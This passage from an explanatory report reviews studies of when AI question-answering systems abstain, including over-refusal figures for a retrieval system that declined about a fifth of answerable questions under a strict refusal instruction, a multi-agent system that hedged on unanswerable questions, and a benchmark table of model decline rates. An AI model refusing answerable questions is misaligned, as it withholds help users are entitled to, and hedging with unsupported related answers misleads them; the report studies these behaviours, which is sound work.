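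In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how often systems that answer questions about 245 Korean policy reports responded to unanswerable questions and declined answerable ones. Experts reviewed 100 questions, ten of them unanswerable from the reports. A plain retrieval system, which finds eight passages and answers from them, declined all ten. It also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each of three runs, so nearly two-thirds of its abstentions were on answerable questions.

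In about half of these cases, at least one of the eight passages supported the answer, and the researchers blame the system's strict instruction to refuse. In the other half, the search had found none of the supporting passages that the experts had marked. A model is right to decline when it hasn't seen the evidence, and the fix is a better search. Loosening the instruction in those cases would mostly encourage the model to make up answers.

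At the firm's costs, the strict instruction's 18 needless abstentions cost $3,600. Preventing a fabrication saves a net $800, after the $200 that someone still has to spend confirming that the answer isn't there. If the system would otherwise have got all 18 questions right, the instruction saves money overall only if it prevents at least five of the ten possible fabrications.

By contrast, MARO, a more elaborate system with five cooperating agents, declined none of the answerable questions, but it never declined an unanswerable one outright either. It hedged on seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions, usually by saying that the information was missing and then offering something related. With a final check that could replace an unsupported answer with a refusal, MARO declined eight of the ten unanswerable questions, but also six to eight of the 90 answerable ones. The rates on unanswerable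 questions are imprecise because there were only ten of them.

The format of a test can change how often a model abstains as much as training does. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took groups of five multiple-choice questions about the same passage and removed the right answers to two of them. In one version, they listed the remaining options for all five questions together, and the model could leave a question unmatched. In the other, they presented each question separately, with "none of these" as an option. The table shows the results for four of the eleven models.

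| Model | Answered, answer removed: shared list | Answered, answer removed: printed "none" | Declined, answer present: shared list | Declined, answer present: printed "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 52.2% | 0% | 10.9% |

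The printed option made all eleven models answer fewer of the questions whose correct answer was missing, but it also made ten of them decline more of the questions they could have answered. For those ten, the change looks like a trade-off caused by a greater overall tendency to decline. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved on both measures, which a greater tendency to decline can't explain on its own. Having fewer options may have made it easier for the model to detect that the right one was missing.

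Accuracy can hide these differences. With the shared list, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite each got about 75% of the answerable questions right. Out of 100 questions, 40 of them unanswerable, both would give about 45 right answers, but 3.6 Flash would give about 17 wrong ones and Flash-Lite about 40. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, their scores would be about 28 and 5.

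Both studies count every declined answerable question as a loss of helpfulness, including questions the model would have got wrong. Their figures therefore overstate how many right answers abstention withholds. A better test would be to give the model each declined question again without letting it abstain, then count how many of its answers were right.

### Training on long inputs

None of these training methods used anything like a 300-page file. Li and Gu's payphone problem is two sentences long, *CALIBER* trained on maths problems, and Franzone and colleagues gave their models ten passages per question. They also used a general test alongside their legal one, and left out 27 of its 400 examples because those were longer than 4,096 tokens, or about six pages.

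Li and Gu's method would also teach a model little about its own decline. It works because the copy with the instruction abstains where the original answers. The lawyer's question about the notice period is answerable, so the copy, following its instruction, answers it. If it picks the same wrong clause, both models answer "thirty days" and the training changes almost nothing.

A reward for accurate confidence could work better because it depends on whether the answer is right. A developer could ask the model the same question with the contract alone and with the whole file, mark both answers, and reward confidence that matches the results. Marking needn't be expensive, because software can write documents around made-up facts, as Roig's does, so the correct answers are known in advance.

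A model trained to abstain may learn only that long files are risky. It might answer 60% of questions about such files correctly and report 60% confidence every time. With a penalty of 4 points per error, it should then decline them all, which would withhold 60 right answers per hundred questions. To keep those answers, training would have to teach the model which of its answers about the same file are wrong.
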